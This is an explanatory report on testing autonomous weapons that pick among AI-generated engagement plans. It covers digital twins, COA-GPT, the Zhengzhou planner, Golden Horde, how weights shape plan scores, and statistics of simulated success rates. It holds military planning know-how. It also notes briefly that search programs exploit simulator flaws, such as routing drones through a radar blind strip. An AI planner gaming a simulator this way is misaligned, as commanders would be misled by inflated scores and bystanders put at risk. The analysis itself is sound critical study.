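# Digital twin testing of autonomous weapons that choose among AI-generated engagement plans

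## What is a digital twin of a weapon, and what is being tested?

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, updated with data from that system. Jet engine makers use twins to predict when a given engine will need repair. Armed forces have adopted the idea for weapons, where physical tests are expensive and often destroy the weapon.

Some military planning systems use such models to try out plans. They generate many candidate plans for an engagement, run each in a simulation of the weapon and its surroundings, and then offer the highest-scoring plans to a person or select one automatically. A plan's score is typically the share of simulated runs in which it worked. How far the score can be trusted depends on what the simulation contains, which part of the weapon it tests, and how often anyone has compared it with real flights. The public evidence consists of separate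 demonstrations of twins, experiments with planning software, flight tests and combat records. Searches of the public record have found no account that connects all four for a single fielded weapon.

### The weapon and the plan

Definitions of an autonomous weapon usually start from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting here means identifying the target to engage. The Department therefore classes a missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by the pilot as semi-autonomous, however sophisticated the steering. A weapon is also semi-autonomous if an operator picks a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count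 as a specific group. The Department calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator can step in and stop an engagement. Such a weapon is still autonomous because it can go ahead if the operator does nothing.

That wording may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an update, with a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to June 5, which puts the deadline at September 3. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and news searches to early October found no published text, though one may exist. Just Security also complained that "autonomous weapons" has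 no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower categories with one another, so it helps to check which definition a writer is using.

An engagement plan specifies which systems act in a single engagement, against what, by what route and in what order. The directive's glossary has no entry for these plans. Military planners would call such a plan a course of action, though they also use that term for much larger operations. The option set is the group of candidate plans that the software generates for a person or the system to choose from.

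Whether a system that works through option sets counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what the plans contain and who picks. Suppose software offers a commander twenty plans and she approves one. If the plan names a particular radar as the target, a person has selected that target and the weapon looks semi-autonomous under the directive. If the plan sends drones to search an area for any radar of a certain type, she has selected a plan but no target. The drones' software will do that later, without her, and the weapon is autonomous. It is also autonomous if the software picks the top-scoring plan and carries it out with nobody choosing the targets at all. (Whether approving a plan from such a list satisfies legal standards for human control is a separate dispute, which the glossary does not settle.)

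### Model, shadow and twin

Engineers often classify simulations of real equipment, such as a specific reconnaissance drone, by which way data automatically flows between the equipment and the simulation.

A digital model of drone number 12 is a simulation that engineers built from design documents and perhaps some early test flights. If a hard landing slightly bends the drone's wing, the simulated wing stays straight until somebody edits the file.

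A digital shadow receives data automatically from the drone but sends none back. After each flight, number 12's battery capacity, engine temperatures and vibration readings go into the simulation, so the simulated drone ages along with the real one.

A digital twin in the strict sense also sends data from the simulation back to the weapon. When the simulation shows that the worn battery will not last the trip home against a headwind, the twin sends a new reserve limit to number 12's flight computer.

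Many definitions are looser than this. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *WeaponONE demonstrates Digital Twin technologies that deliver software-defined capabilities* (2021) describes twins as virtual representations synchronized with their physical counterparts, "such as a weapon", which leaves open whether data must also flow back to the physical system. That return flow matters less for judging predictions, because the incoming data tie the simulation to this drone in its present state, and sending data back is a way of using the result. A reasonable minimum requirement for a twin is therefore that data from the real system keep the model current.

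Much of what military programmes call a twin may not meet even that standard. One example is the demonstration the laboratory announced from WeaponONE, its programme for the digital engineering of weapons. It used Gray Wolf, a prototype swarming cruise missile, in a simulated 24-hour cycle of air tasking (the daily routine by which an air force assigns missions). Sirota (2021), in *AFRL demos digital twin capability with Gray Wolf swarming weapon system*, reported that the flight was virtual. The testers combined simulation data with data from what she called a battlefield environment, and sent the result over an Air Force network back to the digital twins. This formed a loop, but with a simulated missile instead of the real one the definition requires. Breaking Defense (2021) also placed this first test of the prototype "in virtual space", though it added that Gray Wolf flight-test data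 were available to help build up the twin. Past flight data can make a simulation much better, but they don't provide a live link to a particular missile.

The term has also been used more broadly. Air & Space Forces Magazine linked "digital twinning" to an online Colosseum in which vendors' systems could fight each other virtually. Such an arena may contain digital twins, but it is not itself a twin of anything.

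A generic model that engineers have checked carefully against flights can predict better than a poorly built digital twin with a live feed. But "we tested it in the digital twin" suggests that the model is tied to a real weapon in its current condition, when it may only be a generic model of that type of weapon. It helps to ask when data from a real weapon last entered the model, and from which weapon. For missiles, the answer will often be disappointing, because a missile has no flight history of its own until the flight that destroys it. A drone that returns from its flights is a much better candidate for a true twin because it builds up that history.

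Data links on one's own side also cannot keep a model of the opponent's air defences current, because the opponent does not share readings from them. Even with an excellent twin of number 12, the rest of the simulated battle consists of ordinary models built from intelligence, past observation and guesswork.

### Vehicle, software, plan

A report that a weapon passed its tests may refer to the vehicle, its decision-making software or an individual plan. Vehicle tests check whether the drone flies as far as its makers promise, whether its sensors work in rain and whether its radio survives vibration. Software tests examine the code that generates plans, ranks them or picks targets in flight. Plan tests examine a single plan, such as a specific route to a specific place on Tuesday morning.

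A good test result for the drone, its software or a plan does not show that the other two will work. A sound drone can carry software that mistakes a decoy for a target. Software that ranks plans well across a thousand practice scenarios can still rank a poor plan first in the next one, and its average record does not reveal that this is the bad case. A plan can also fail when the drone and software both perform as specified, for example because the route crosses a valley where the radio link drops out and the simulation did not include the valley's effect on radio.

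CSIS argues that the drone that delivers force is now only part of the system, and that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that view, planning software now used in headquarters could need testing as a weapon.

The 2023 directive goes partway in this direction. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must also approve it before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt class, most of which are defensive. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or the enemy countermeasures it is likely to meet differ substantially from those in the original approval. These approvals cover weapon systems. For individual plans, the Department of Defense relies on commanders, who must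 use the weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and certification. Testing one plan in simulation before a mission is therefore closer to mission planning than to the work of a test office.

### Months before, or minutes before

Developmental tests show whether a system meets its design requirements, and operational tests show whether it works for its intended users in realistic conditions. For both, the Department of Defense says that systems should function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" and that testers should look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Testing during development can take years, so if a flight contradicts the simulation, engineers have time to find out why and correct the discrepancy.

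Testing a plan shortly before a mission is much less thorough than development testing. Planners may have only hours or minutes to enter the latest weather, positions and intelligence, run the candidate plans, and compare scores. They cannot fly a plan first to check its score. Running the simulation also cannot expose faults in the model. If the model overstates the drone's range by a tenth, every plan that relies on that range will look better than it is, no matter how many times it is run. A pre-mission score is therefore only as reliable as the model was when development testing ended, and less reliable if the model has since become outdated.

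The two kinds of testing start to merge when software changes quickly. The directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. After initial operational testing, it requires appropriate checks that further changes have not degraded critical safety features, with modelling and simulation "used whenever feasible". Sirota described the ambition behind the Gray Wolf demonstration as updating a weapon's software in mid-flight, when simulation is about the only test that could be done in time.

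### The ladder of evidence

Between a simulated run and a real engagement lie several intermediate steps, each of which swaps something simulated for something real.

| Step | What is real | What is still simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Nothing during the run, though past data may have shaped the model | Vehicle, surroundings and opponent |
| Software in the loop | The weapon's own code | The computer that normally runs it, the vehicle, the opponent |
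| Hardware in the loop | The code on its actual computer, sometimes with real sensors | Motion, scenery and opponent |
| Live aircraft, simulated opponents | An aircraft in real air | Opponents, which reach the aircraft as data, and usually the firing of weapons |
| Full live test | Aircraft, weapon and physical targets on a range | The enemy's intentions, which friendly crews act out |
| Combat | Everything | Nothing |

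The steps are not always this distinct. In a June 2025 item, Air Force Materiel Command described ground test as the stage at which a system undergoes real-world testing in a controlled setting before it flies, which can cover several kinds of rig. Based on public accounts, the Gray Wolf demonstration belongs among the lowest steps, which the table lists first.

Tests at the bottom of the ladder can be run in large numbers. In a Monte Carlo simulation, analysts run the same plan many times while randomly varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and the moment at which an opponent reacts, and count how often it succeeds. If it succeeds in 870 of 1,000 runs, the estimated success rate is 87 percent. No air force could fly a plan a thousand times, but the simulated conditions vary only within the limits that the analysts set. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing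 as required under given conditions, and robustness as holding up under a variety of circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. A Monte Carlo simulation gives fairly direct evidence of reliability under the simulated conditions, but much less evidence of robustness to conditions that nobody thought to include.

Someone also has to define success. The Department's definition of an unintended engagement includes force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, as well as unacceptable collateral damage. A simulation that counts only hits on the intended target would score some of those engagements as successes.

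Trials higher up the ladder are scarcer and, up to a point, more convincing. Combat, at the top, is fully real and so provides the most relevant evidence. That evidence is not always the most informative, because nobody can control the conditions or repeat the event, and it is often unclear afterwards why a weapon missed.

The vehicle, its planning software and the plan will usually have been tested to different levels. A drone may have flown for years, including in combat, while its planning software may have got only as far as flights against simulated opponents. A plan the software produced this morning has been tested only in simulation, and in most cases that will still be true when someone has to approve it. When a programme cites its flight record in support of a plan's score, I think the main thing to examine is how much less the plan has been tested than the vehicle.

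Testers try to bridge this gap through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that a model is built as specified, for example that the code for drag computes the drag the design document calls for. Validation checks that the model matches reality well enough for the question at hand, in practice by comparing results from a low step on the ladder with results from a higher one. In accreditation, a responsible authority decides whether to accept the model for a stated use. Acceptance is limited to that use because a model good enough to predict a drone's fuel consumption may be useless for predicting what happens when an opponent jams its radio. In Directive 3000.09, "verification and validation" mostly refers to the weapon's own hardware and software, so a weapon can pass both even if the simulation behind its plans has not been verified or validated.

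Accreditation also involves institutions, including the Pentagon's test office, which has surveyed digital twins. The official methods may soon change, because the White House gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standardized ways of testing national security AI. It asked for them at "appropriate classification levels", so outsiders may see only part of the result.

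A plan and its score raise three questions. How did the software produce and test the set of options? How accurate are such predictions when real aircraft fly, and when a real enemy fights back? What can the person who must approve the plan check in the time available?

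## How are thousands of engagement plans generated and simulated before flight?

Plan-testing software generally takes in the situation and the commander's limits, generates candidate plans, discards those that break a rule, simulates the rest many times, scores the results, and ranks the plans so that a person or the system can pick one. Some systems skip a step or change the order.

Military staffs already do something similar by hand. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write that staffs usually analyse the mission, develop courses of action, analyse those options through wargames and simulations, and then make a decision. Although two of the three researchers work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, they write that, because of secrecy, few technical details or test results are public for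 systems that automate the whole sequence.

One of the fullest public examples is a research system from Zhengzhou University in China. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner and a simulator in which bombers and escort fighters attack a defended command centre on a two-dimensional map. The simulated aircraft do not correspond to real ones, so this is an ordinary simulation, not a digital twin. But the system includes all six steps, and the paper gives numbers for most of them.

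### From a situation to a set of plans

The software first needs data on where everything is and what the commander wants. One example is COA-GPT, a US Army research system that uses a language model to write plans. In the experiments reported in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), the model received a one-sentence mission, a description of a river and its four bridges, and a list of the type, side and exact position of every unit, including the enemy's.

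In a real operation, the enemy half of that list consists of estimates, some old and some wrong. Park and colleagues point out that staffs plan around what they expect the enemy to do, so a bad prediction can ruin an otherwise sound plan. Later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the simulation normally starts from the same list.

A commander's limits can be harder to enter into the software than positions. She may assume that nothing will fly over a certain village, but the software applies that limit only if someone enters it. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the manager of the COA-GPT programme describes communicating intent to machines across a scattered team as a major scientific hurdle. The current version of COA-GPT lets leaders draw on a shared map as well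 as type.

The software then generates candidates, usually by search, reinforcement learning, a language model or some mixture of these.

A search program needs a defined set of possible plans and a way to compare them. With six routes, five launch times and four mixes of drones, it can try all 120 combinations. Realistic problems have far too many combinations for that, so the program changes one feature at a time, keeps the changes that improve the estimated result, and repeats. Search works well with numerical limits such as fuel, but it cannot propose plans outside the set that engineers defined. It also tends to exploit errors in the simulator. For example, if the simulated radar has a blind strip along the edge of the map, a good search program will eventually route every drone through it.

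In reinforcement learning, a program fights the simulated battle repeatedly, receives points for good results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Goecks and Waytowich report that one such system needed 112,000 simulated battles to reach its best performance on a single scenario. Training usually produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, which is much harder for a commander to read beforehand than a plan. Huang and colleagues add that these policies are often closely tied to their training conditions and may do badly when someone introduces a new aircraft or changes a weapon's range.

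Language models can write a plan from a description in seconds without training on the particular scenario, so a new map or a different force requires only a new description. They are weak with numbers and geometry. Huang and colleagues list conflicting orders, exceeded resource limits and physically impossible manoeuvres among the typical faults, and a plan that reads well can contain any of them.

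How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Huang and colleagues ran plans from four general-purpose language models against the same simulated opponent. Plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each succeeded in about 49 percent of runs, GLM-5's in 13 percent, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's in under 3 percent.

The paper's own planner divides the work among software agents. One looks for routes, another estimates each route's likely success, losses and time, and a third turns the routes into a schedule for all the aircraft. The planner succeeded in 61 percent of runs in the same test. The paper's headline claim, a 19.4 percent relative improvement over a language model that writes the plan in one go, comes from a different test against the simplest opponent available. The success rate in that test rose from 72 to 86 percent, a gain of 14 percentage points.

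The next step is to check each plan against fixed rules, which takes little computation and avoids simulating plans that could never work. In the Zhengzhou system, a rule-based checker examines each plan's resources, timing and order of actions. If a plan fails, the checker returns a list of violations to the planner, which repairs the plan and resubmits it.

The published COA-GPT prompt handles much of this by instructing the model to give every friendly unit an order and to make each plan feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. It also asks the model to explain why the plan meets these criteria, so the model is checking its own work. In the prompt's sample plan, one order uses a command that is not on the permitted list, and an aviation unit's order carries an infantry unit's identification number. These errors may have done no harm in the experiments, but a few lines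 of ordinary code would have caught both.

Rule checks cover only what someone has managed to write as a rule. "Stay out of this area" is easy to write, but the legal requirement that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage calls for judgement, and a checker can apply it only as a threshold chosen in advance. Rules can also be too strict. If a safety margin is twice as wide as it needs to be, the software may throw out the best plan without the commander ever knowing it existed.

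### Simulating the survivors

For each run, the simulator needs a plan, a starting situation, models of everything else in the battle, and a random seed (a number that fixes how the chance events turn out). It records what happened, including whether the target was destroyed, what each side lost, and how much ammunition the plan used.

In the Zhengzhou simulator, whether each shot hits is random, with a higher probability at shorter range. The attackers follow their plan exactly while the defenders react, so the result reflects the plan rather than improvisation. A run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, which indicates how abstract the battle is.

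Repeating a simulation is useful only if something varies between runs. Goecks and Waytowich had each version of COA-GPT write five plans and ran each plan ten times, for 50 runs per version. But StarCraft II, the video game they used as a simulator, is mostly deterministic, and they attribute the spread in their results to differences among the plans. Ten runs of the same plan therefore gave much less information than ten independent trials would have.

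The choice of simulated opponent can affect a plan's success rate more than the plan itself does. Huang and colleagues ran one set of plans, written by Qwen3-Max-Thinking for their easier scenario, against three opponents. The plans succeeded in 7 percent of runs against the simplest opponent, 4 percent against one the researchers had trained to predict the attackers' movements, and 67 percent against one controlled by GLM-5, an off-the-shelf language model.

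The opponent can also change which plan looks best. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues tested seven plans against the simplest opponent, the trained opponent, and a version of the trained opponent that was trained without extra emphasis on the bombers. A different plan came first against each. Plan 3 came first against the simplest opponent, with 84 percent, but tied for last against the trained one, with 53 percent. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the comparison may have used fewer runs than the 100 that the paper's appendix gives as standard. Several of the rates, such as 53.3 percent, cannot come from 100 runs but would fit 15 or 30.

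Huang and colleagues treat the trained opponent as the better test because it defeats more plans. A harder opponent exposes weaknesses that an easy one misses, but it isn't necessarily more realistic. An invincible opponent would defeat every plan, so testing against it would provide no information. The paper reports no comparison between the trained opponent and a real air defence, so a commander can't use the experiment to decide which of the three winners to prefer.

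The enemy in COA-GPT's test scenario was even simpler. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the river crossings and opened fire when something came into range, while its aircraft flew a set patrol. Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic enemy commander as future work.

The US Air Force is still working on the same problem. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reported on a November 2026 talk by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis division. Niewood said the Air Force planned to use its AI tools to explore the enemy's courses of action as well as its own. He also said the service did not really know how to incorporate the fog of war, even on its own side, and that AI "personas" of commanders might help. The Zhengzhou results suggest some caution about such personas, because the opponent run by GLM-5 was easier to beat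 than the simplest opponent in five of six comparisons and equal to it in the sixth.

### Scoring and ranking

After the runs, the software reduces each plan's record to a few numbers and usually combines them into one. The Zhengzhou score has the form

score = a × success rate − b × losses and ammunition − c × departure from the planned route

where a, b and c are weights that the designers choose. The last term penalizes plans that the simulated aircraft could not follow closely.

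The game scored COA-GPT's plans. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it eliminated. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for retreating over a bridge, so losing one friendly unit cancels out eliminating one enemy unit. The published list of points includes no reward for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission, and no penalty for harming bystanders.

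*WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, warns that plans optimized for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat old mistakes of attrition warfare, and argues for testing legal and ethical constraints as well. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major who used COA-GPT as his main case, similarly criticizes overreliance on quantitative metrics.

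*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra and Kanhai, 2026) presents a small benchmark with more elaborate scoring that also grades how well a plan agrees with US Army doctrine. But the grade comes from a rule of thumb, the plan-quality score is synthetic, and Vidra and Kanhai say the benchmark is not an operational system.

Even if every number is right, the choice of weights can determine which plan scores highest. For each of the three invented plans below, the total is the success rate, minus bystander harm multiplied by a weight, minus cost.

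| Plan | Success (% of runs) | Bystander harmed (% of runs) | Cost (points) | Total with harm weight 1 | Total with harm weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 | 10 | **68** | 44 |
| B | 82 | 4 | 14 | 64 | **56** |
| C | 76 | 8 | 5 | 63 | 47 |

Plan A ranks first when harm has a weight of 1. Raising that weight above 1.5 puts B ahead of A, and at 3, B ranks first and A last. If the harm weight stays at 1 and the cost weight triples instead, C ranks first. Changing the weights can therefore put any of the three plans first, without new simulations or new information about the plans.

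A harm weight of 1 means that one extra percentage point of success is worth one extra percentage point of risk that a bystander gets hurt. Few commanders would describe the tradeoff that way, and many would want to know who chose the weight. A display that shows only the totals hides this tradeoff. Showing all three columns at least lets the commander see that plan A harms a bystander in about one run in eight.

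Ranking the plans can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. The top five may be small variations on one idea, which leaves the commander with fewer real options than five. The top plan's score is also likely to be too high, because choosing the highest of many imprecise scores favors plans that were overestimated.

Huang and colleagues tested whether simulating the plans improves on reading them. They had a language model and human experts rank seven plans by reading them, then compared both rankings with the simulated one. The language model put three plans in the same place as the simulation. The human experts matched it on five and swapped the top two. Huang and colleagues conclude that expert judgement cannot fully replace simulation, but their table suggests that simulation added very little to what the experts had already worked out about these seven plans. The comparison also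 assumes that the simulated ranking is correct, which is itself in doubt.

Finally, the system either shows the plans to someone or picks one. The 2024 version of COA-GPT displayed each plan with a name, a purpose and a map, and the user chose one and suggested changes. The simulation ran only after the user had approved the final plan, so the user approved it without seeing the scores. The Zhengzhou system ranks the plans before reporting to the commander. Ranking has more influence as the lists get longer. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in US Air Force experiments in 2025, two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. That is roughly 300 per problem, so most of the selection happens when the list is sorted.

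### COA-GPT, from a video game to Fort Irwin

Goecks and Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory tested COA-GPT on a scenario called Operation TigerClaw. Sixteen friendly units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, or a related model that also accepts images. It gave each unit a single order at the start, which the unit followed for the rest of the battle.

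Without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than all earlier reinforcement-learning systems, and the version with images roughly matched them. Two rounds of comments raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert's average over 15 plays of the scenario.

That is a strong result for a system that takes seconds to produce a plan. The human comments, however, were the same two scripted instructions every time, one to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation and one on how to divide the remaining forces. The experiment therefore shows that COA-GPT can follow good advice, but it didn't test whether a tired officer who is short of time would know what advice to give.

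COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because it gives orders only once, while the human expert and the reinforcement-learning systems could adjust throughout. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. The expert and the best COA-GPT version had nearly equal total scores, so a commander who saw only those scores would miss the difference in casualties.

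COA-GPT has since moved from the game into a field exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026. According to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, a release from DVIDS, the US military's media service, about 10,000 participants were trying out more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations there. The Army Research Laboratory said the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. It also called COA-GPT an experimental testbed and said future work would examine how such tools change the responsibilities of planning staffs.

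The laboratory's announcement, published midway through the exercise, gives no performance results, such as success rates, a comparison with plans from a human staff, or the number of plans that soldiers rejected. The trial tested the planning software and how soldiers work with it, and the announcement doesn't mention any weapon carrying out one of the plans. The 2024 scores are also a poor guide to the 2026 version, because the laboratory says researchers can now swap the system's components freely, and the language model may well be a different one.

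### What the weapons programmes tested

The programmes that involved weapons mostly tested things other than engagement plans. In the WeaponONE demonstration, which included a virtual flight of the Gray Wolf missile, the Air Force Research Laboratory evaluated changes to the missile's software. The digital twins ran on high-performance computers and used machine learning to compare possible upgrades. The system was then meant to send the best one back to the weapons, either almost immediately or in time for the next day's missions. The laboratory's announcement mentions choosing a "course of action", but in context this appears to mean choosing which upgrade to install.

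The laboratory said in January 2021 that it would spend the coming year turning its prototypes into "real" digital twins that exchange data with physical weapons in both directions. That April, Aviation Today reported that the manager of its Digital Twin Lab had told a conference that today's twins already exchange data both ways, though he may have been describing digital twins in general. He also said the laboratory was building twins to help plan missions and choose tactics, which would be much closer to plan testing.

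An aircraft carried a physical Gray Wolf prototype on June 9, 2020, a little over seven months before the announcement, but this was a captive-carry test, in which the missile stays attached to the aircraft. Money then ran short, and the laboratory cut the missile programme back to the first of its four planned phases. Sirota reported that the Air Force expected to cancel it once testing finished. That made it unlikely that an upgrade chosen using the twins would be installed and tested on a free-flying missile to see whether it improved performance.

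Golden Horde, another Air Force Research Laboratory programme, started with real weapons and moved towards simulation. It fitted guided bombs with radios so that they could share data and divide targets among themselves in flight. The first flight demonstration revealed problems in the weapons' software, so the team checked new software in hardware-in-the-loop simulation. Janes' *AFRL completes second Golden Horde demonstration, shifts focus to Colosseum* reports that an F-16 dropped four of the bombs in the second demonstration, on February 19, 2021. SIGNAL Magazine's *Networked Munitions Take Flight* reports that this flight resolved the problems.

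The laboratory had planned more demonstrations with weapons from the existing inventory, but Inside Defense reported that the lab would instead prepare one last flight test and put its effort into the Colosseum, a simulation environment with digital twins of weapons. Breaking Defense's *AFRL's Golden Horde To Test Swarming Munitions In Digital 'Colosseum'* described this as a shift from testing the laboratory's own swarming weapons to testing vendors' ideas. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that companies must build their digital models to the government's data standards and interfaces to enter.

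The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* (2021) describes the Colosseum as a chain that runs from software simulation through hardware-in-the-loop tests to surrogate drones, which are cheaper aircraft that stand in for the weapon. The drones let an algorithm fly without using up a bomb. The Colosseum's contests between companies test the vendors' software, not individual plans.

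Golden Horde also shows a cautious way to generate options. Engineers establish a number of group behaviours beforehand, and the swarm uses those instead of inventing new ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet, *GOLDEN HORDE COLOSSEUM*, calls this "play calling", after the set moves of a sports team. Testers can examine each play at length during development, but the swarm has no play for a situation its designers did not foresee.

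The US Navy's OCDSS (Optimized Cross Domain Swarm Sensing) runs thousands of simulations to compare options. According to the Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy successfully demonstrates swarm mission planning tech* (2025), the software finds the best combination of uncrewed vehicles, sensors and arrangement for a mission at sea. A planner might learn from it, for example, that six small boats and two aircraft would watch a harbour better than ten boats. Its output is a choice of equipment and positions for sensing, and the Navy's description does not mention attack.

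OCDSS took part in the Coastal Trident port-security exercise in August 2024, and its developers demonstrated it at a Maryland naval air station in June 2025. A Navy photograph from the demonstration shows an engineer steering an uncrewed system in the water with a game controller, so at least one real vehicle was present. The Navy calls both events successful but gives no figures for how closely the vehicles' performance matched the simulated predictions.

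In a Lockheed Martin demonstration with real drones, software on the ground detected a simulated fuel problem in one drone and offered the operator several new plans within seconds, according to Airforce Technology. The operator picked one, and a second drone took over the mission. The account, which relies on the company, does not mention any simulation of the plans beforehand.

Shephard Media's *BAE Systems harnesses artificial intelligence for air operations planning* reports a $17 million contract under the Air Force's Fight Tonight programme for software that would quickly generate and review many air operations plans and select the most robust. This describes what BAE Systems intended to build, not a test result.

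Most official accounts come from the United States. The Zhengzhou paper is academic work, so it is poor evidence of what China's armed forces use. Comparable official descriptions from Europe, Ukraine and Israel are hard to find, but much of this work is secret, so their scarcity is only weak evidence that nobody there is doing it.

### The users' case for simulation

Test organizations want simulation because it lets them repeat tests cheaply and study conditions that are too dangerous or too scarce to create for real. A test range cannot fire live missiles at a crewed aircraft to see whether it survives, and it is unlikely to own working examples of an opponent's newest radars. *Exploring lethality before it's built*, an article by Cloys for the Air Force Test Center, quotes an adviser at the center who says testers can run thousands of scenarios and push systems past real-world limits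 before anyone builds the hardware. NAVAIR argues that OCDSS reduces the time and money that programmes spend on live tests.

Since 1998, the Test Center's testers have used a simulation called DIADS to represent an enemy's air defences, including how enemy commanders perceive an approaching aircraft. It can run faster than real time for planning, or at normal speed with human operators and real equipment connected. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a test squadron is developing an environment in which AI agents can train and fight against simulated opponents.

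The Test Center also uses simulation during flights. By the late 2010s, engineers in the control room for F-22 fighter tests could compare the aircraft's response with the model's prediction while the pilot was still performing the manoeuvre. They could move on quickly if the two matched, or stop the test before the pilot lost control if they diverged. Engineers could therefore spot a wrong prediction within seconds, a warning that planners don't get because they cannot fly an engagement plan first.

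## What does a simulated success rate establish?

Suppose a plan succeeds in 9,000 of 10,000 simulated runs. The 90 percent can differ from the plan's real chance of success for two unrelated reasons. The 10,000 runs are only a sample of what the simulator could have produced, so another 10,000 would give a slightly different figure. Statisticians call this sampling error. The simulator also differs from the world, which causes model error. Put together,

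simulated rate − real rate = sampling error + model error

Running more simulations reduces sampling error but not model error. A narrow margin of error quoted for a simulated success rate normally covers only sampling error.

### How precise 10,000 runs are

If a share p of n independent runs succeed, the typical size of the sampling error, called the standard error, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

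With p at 0.9 and n at 10,000, the standard error is √(0.09/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is 90 percent plus or minus about 0.6 points. The interval uses only data from the simulator, and it shows roughly where the rate would settle if the simulator ran forever.

Precision grows with the square root of the number of runs. If a plan succeeds in 90 percent of simulated runs, the margin of error is 6 percentage points after a hundred runs and 0.06 after a million. If the plan's real success rate is 75 percent, the million runs still give an estimate that is 15 points too high, with an interval from 89.94 to 90.06 percent.

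Some simulators have no sampling error. According to *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, experts across the services search for good tactics by repeatedly running a combat simulator called JAAM with different inputs. JAAM is deterministic, so a plan that wins once will win every time, however wrong the model is.

How analysts vary the inputs also matters. Gusts differ from flight to flight, but a drone's drag stays much the same, even if engineers do not know its exact value. *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026), a call for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asks bidders to measure both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model, and aleatoric uncertainty, such as sensor noise.

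Mixing random variation between runs with uncertainty about a fixed value can produce a misleading average. Suppose a plan works 99 percent of the time if the drone's drag is low and 81 percent if it is high, and engineers think the two equally likely. A simulation that picks a new drag value for every run will report 90 percent. But the actual drone has one drag value, so its success rate is either 99 or 81 percent. A commander would learn more from seeing both figures, and engineers would see that measuring the drag is worth a test flight.

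### What ten live trials can show

A live trial leaves much less room for modelling error, but live trials are expensive and therefore few. If a weapon succeeds in all ten of its trials, the standard error formula gives zero because the observed failure rate, 1 − p, is zero. Ten successes still don't prove that the weapon is perfect.

A better method is to find how low the true success rate could be before ten straight successes became a surprise. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is p¹⁰. Setting that to 5 percent gives

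p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

Ten successes in ten trials support only a success rate of at least about 74 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One failure among the ten would lower that bound to about 61 percent. At the same confidence level, 29 successes without a failure are needed to support a rate of 90 percent, 59 to support 95 percent, and 299 to support 99 percent.

These figures depend on the trials being independent, which live trials often aren't. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew an experimental fighter, the X-62, through 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. If all 27 succeeded and were independent, they would support a lower bound of just under 90 percent on the success rate. But intercepts on the same flight share the weather and the condition of the sensor. If the intercepts on each flight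 always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only eight trials, and the bound would drop to 69 percent. The right bound is probably between the two, and it would apply only to intercepts like the ones flown.

Small live samples are also bad at exposing a wrong model. Suppose the simulation gives a success rate of 90 percent and the real rate is 75 percent. The weapon would still have about a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least eight times in ten live trials, which most people would take as rough agreement with the simulation. Even seven successes would not prove the simulation wrong, since a weapon with a true rate of 90 percent has about a 7 percent chance of succeeding seven times or fewer.

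Testers can learn more from each flight by recording measurements instead of only success or failure. If the model predicts that a drone will arrive after 14 minutes, give or take 20 seconds, and it arrives after 16, one flight is enough to show that something is wrong.

### What a validation comparison must match

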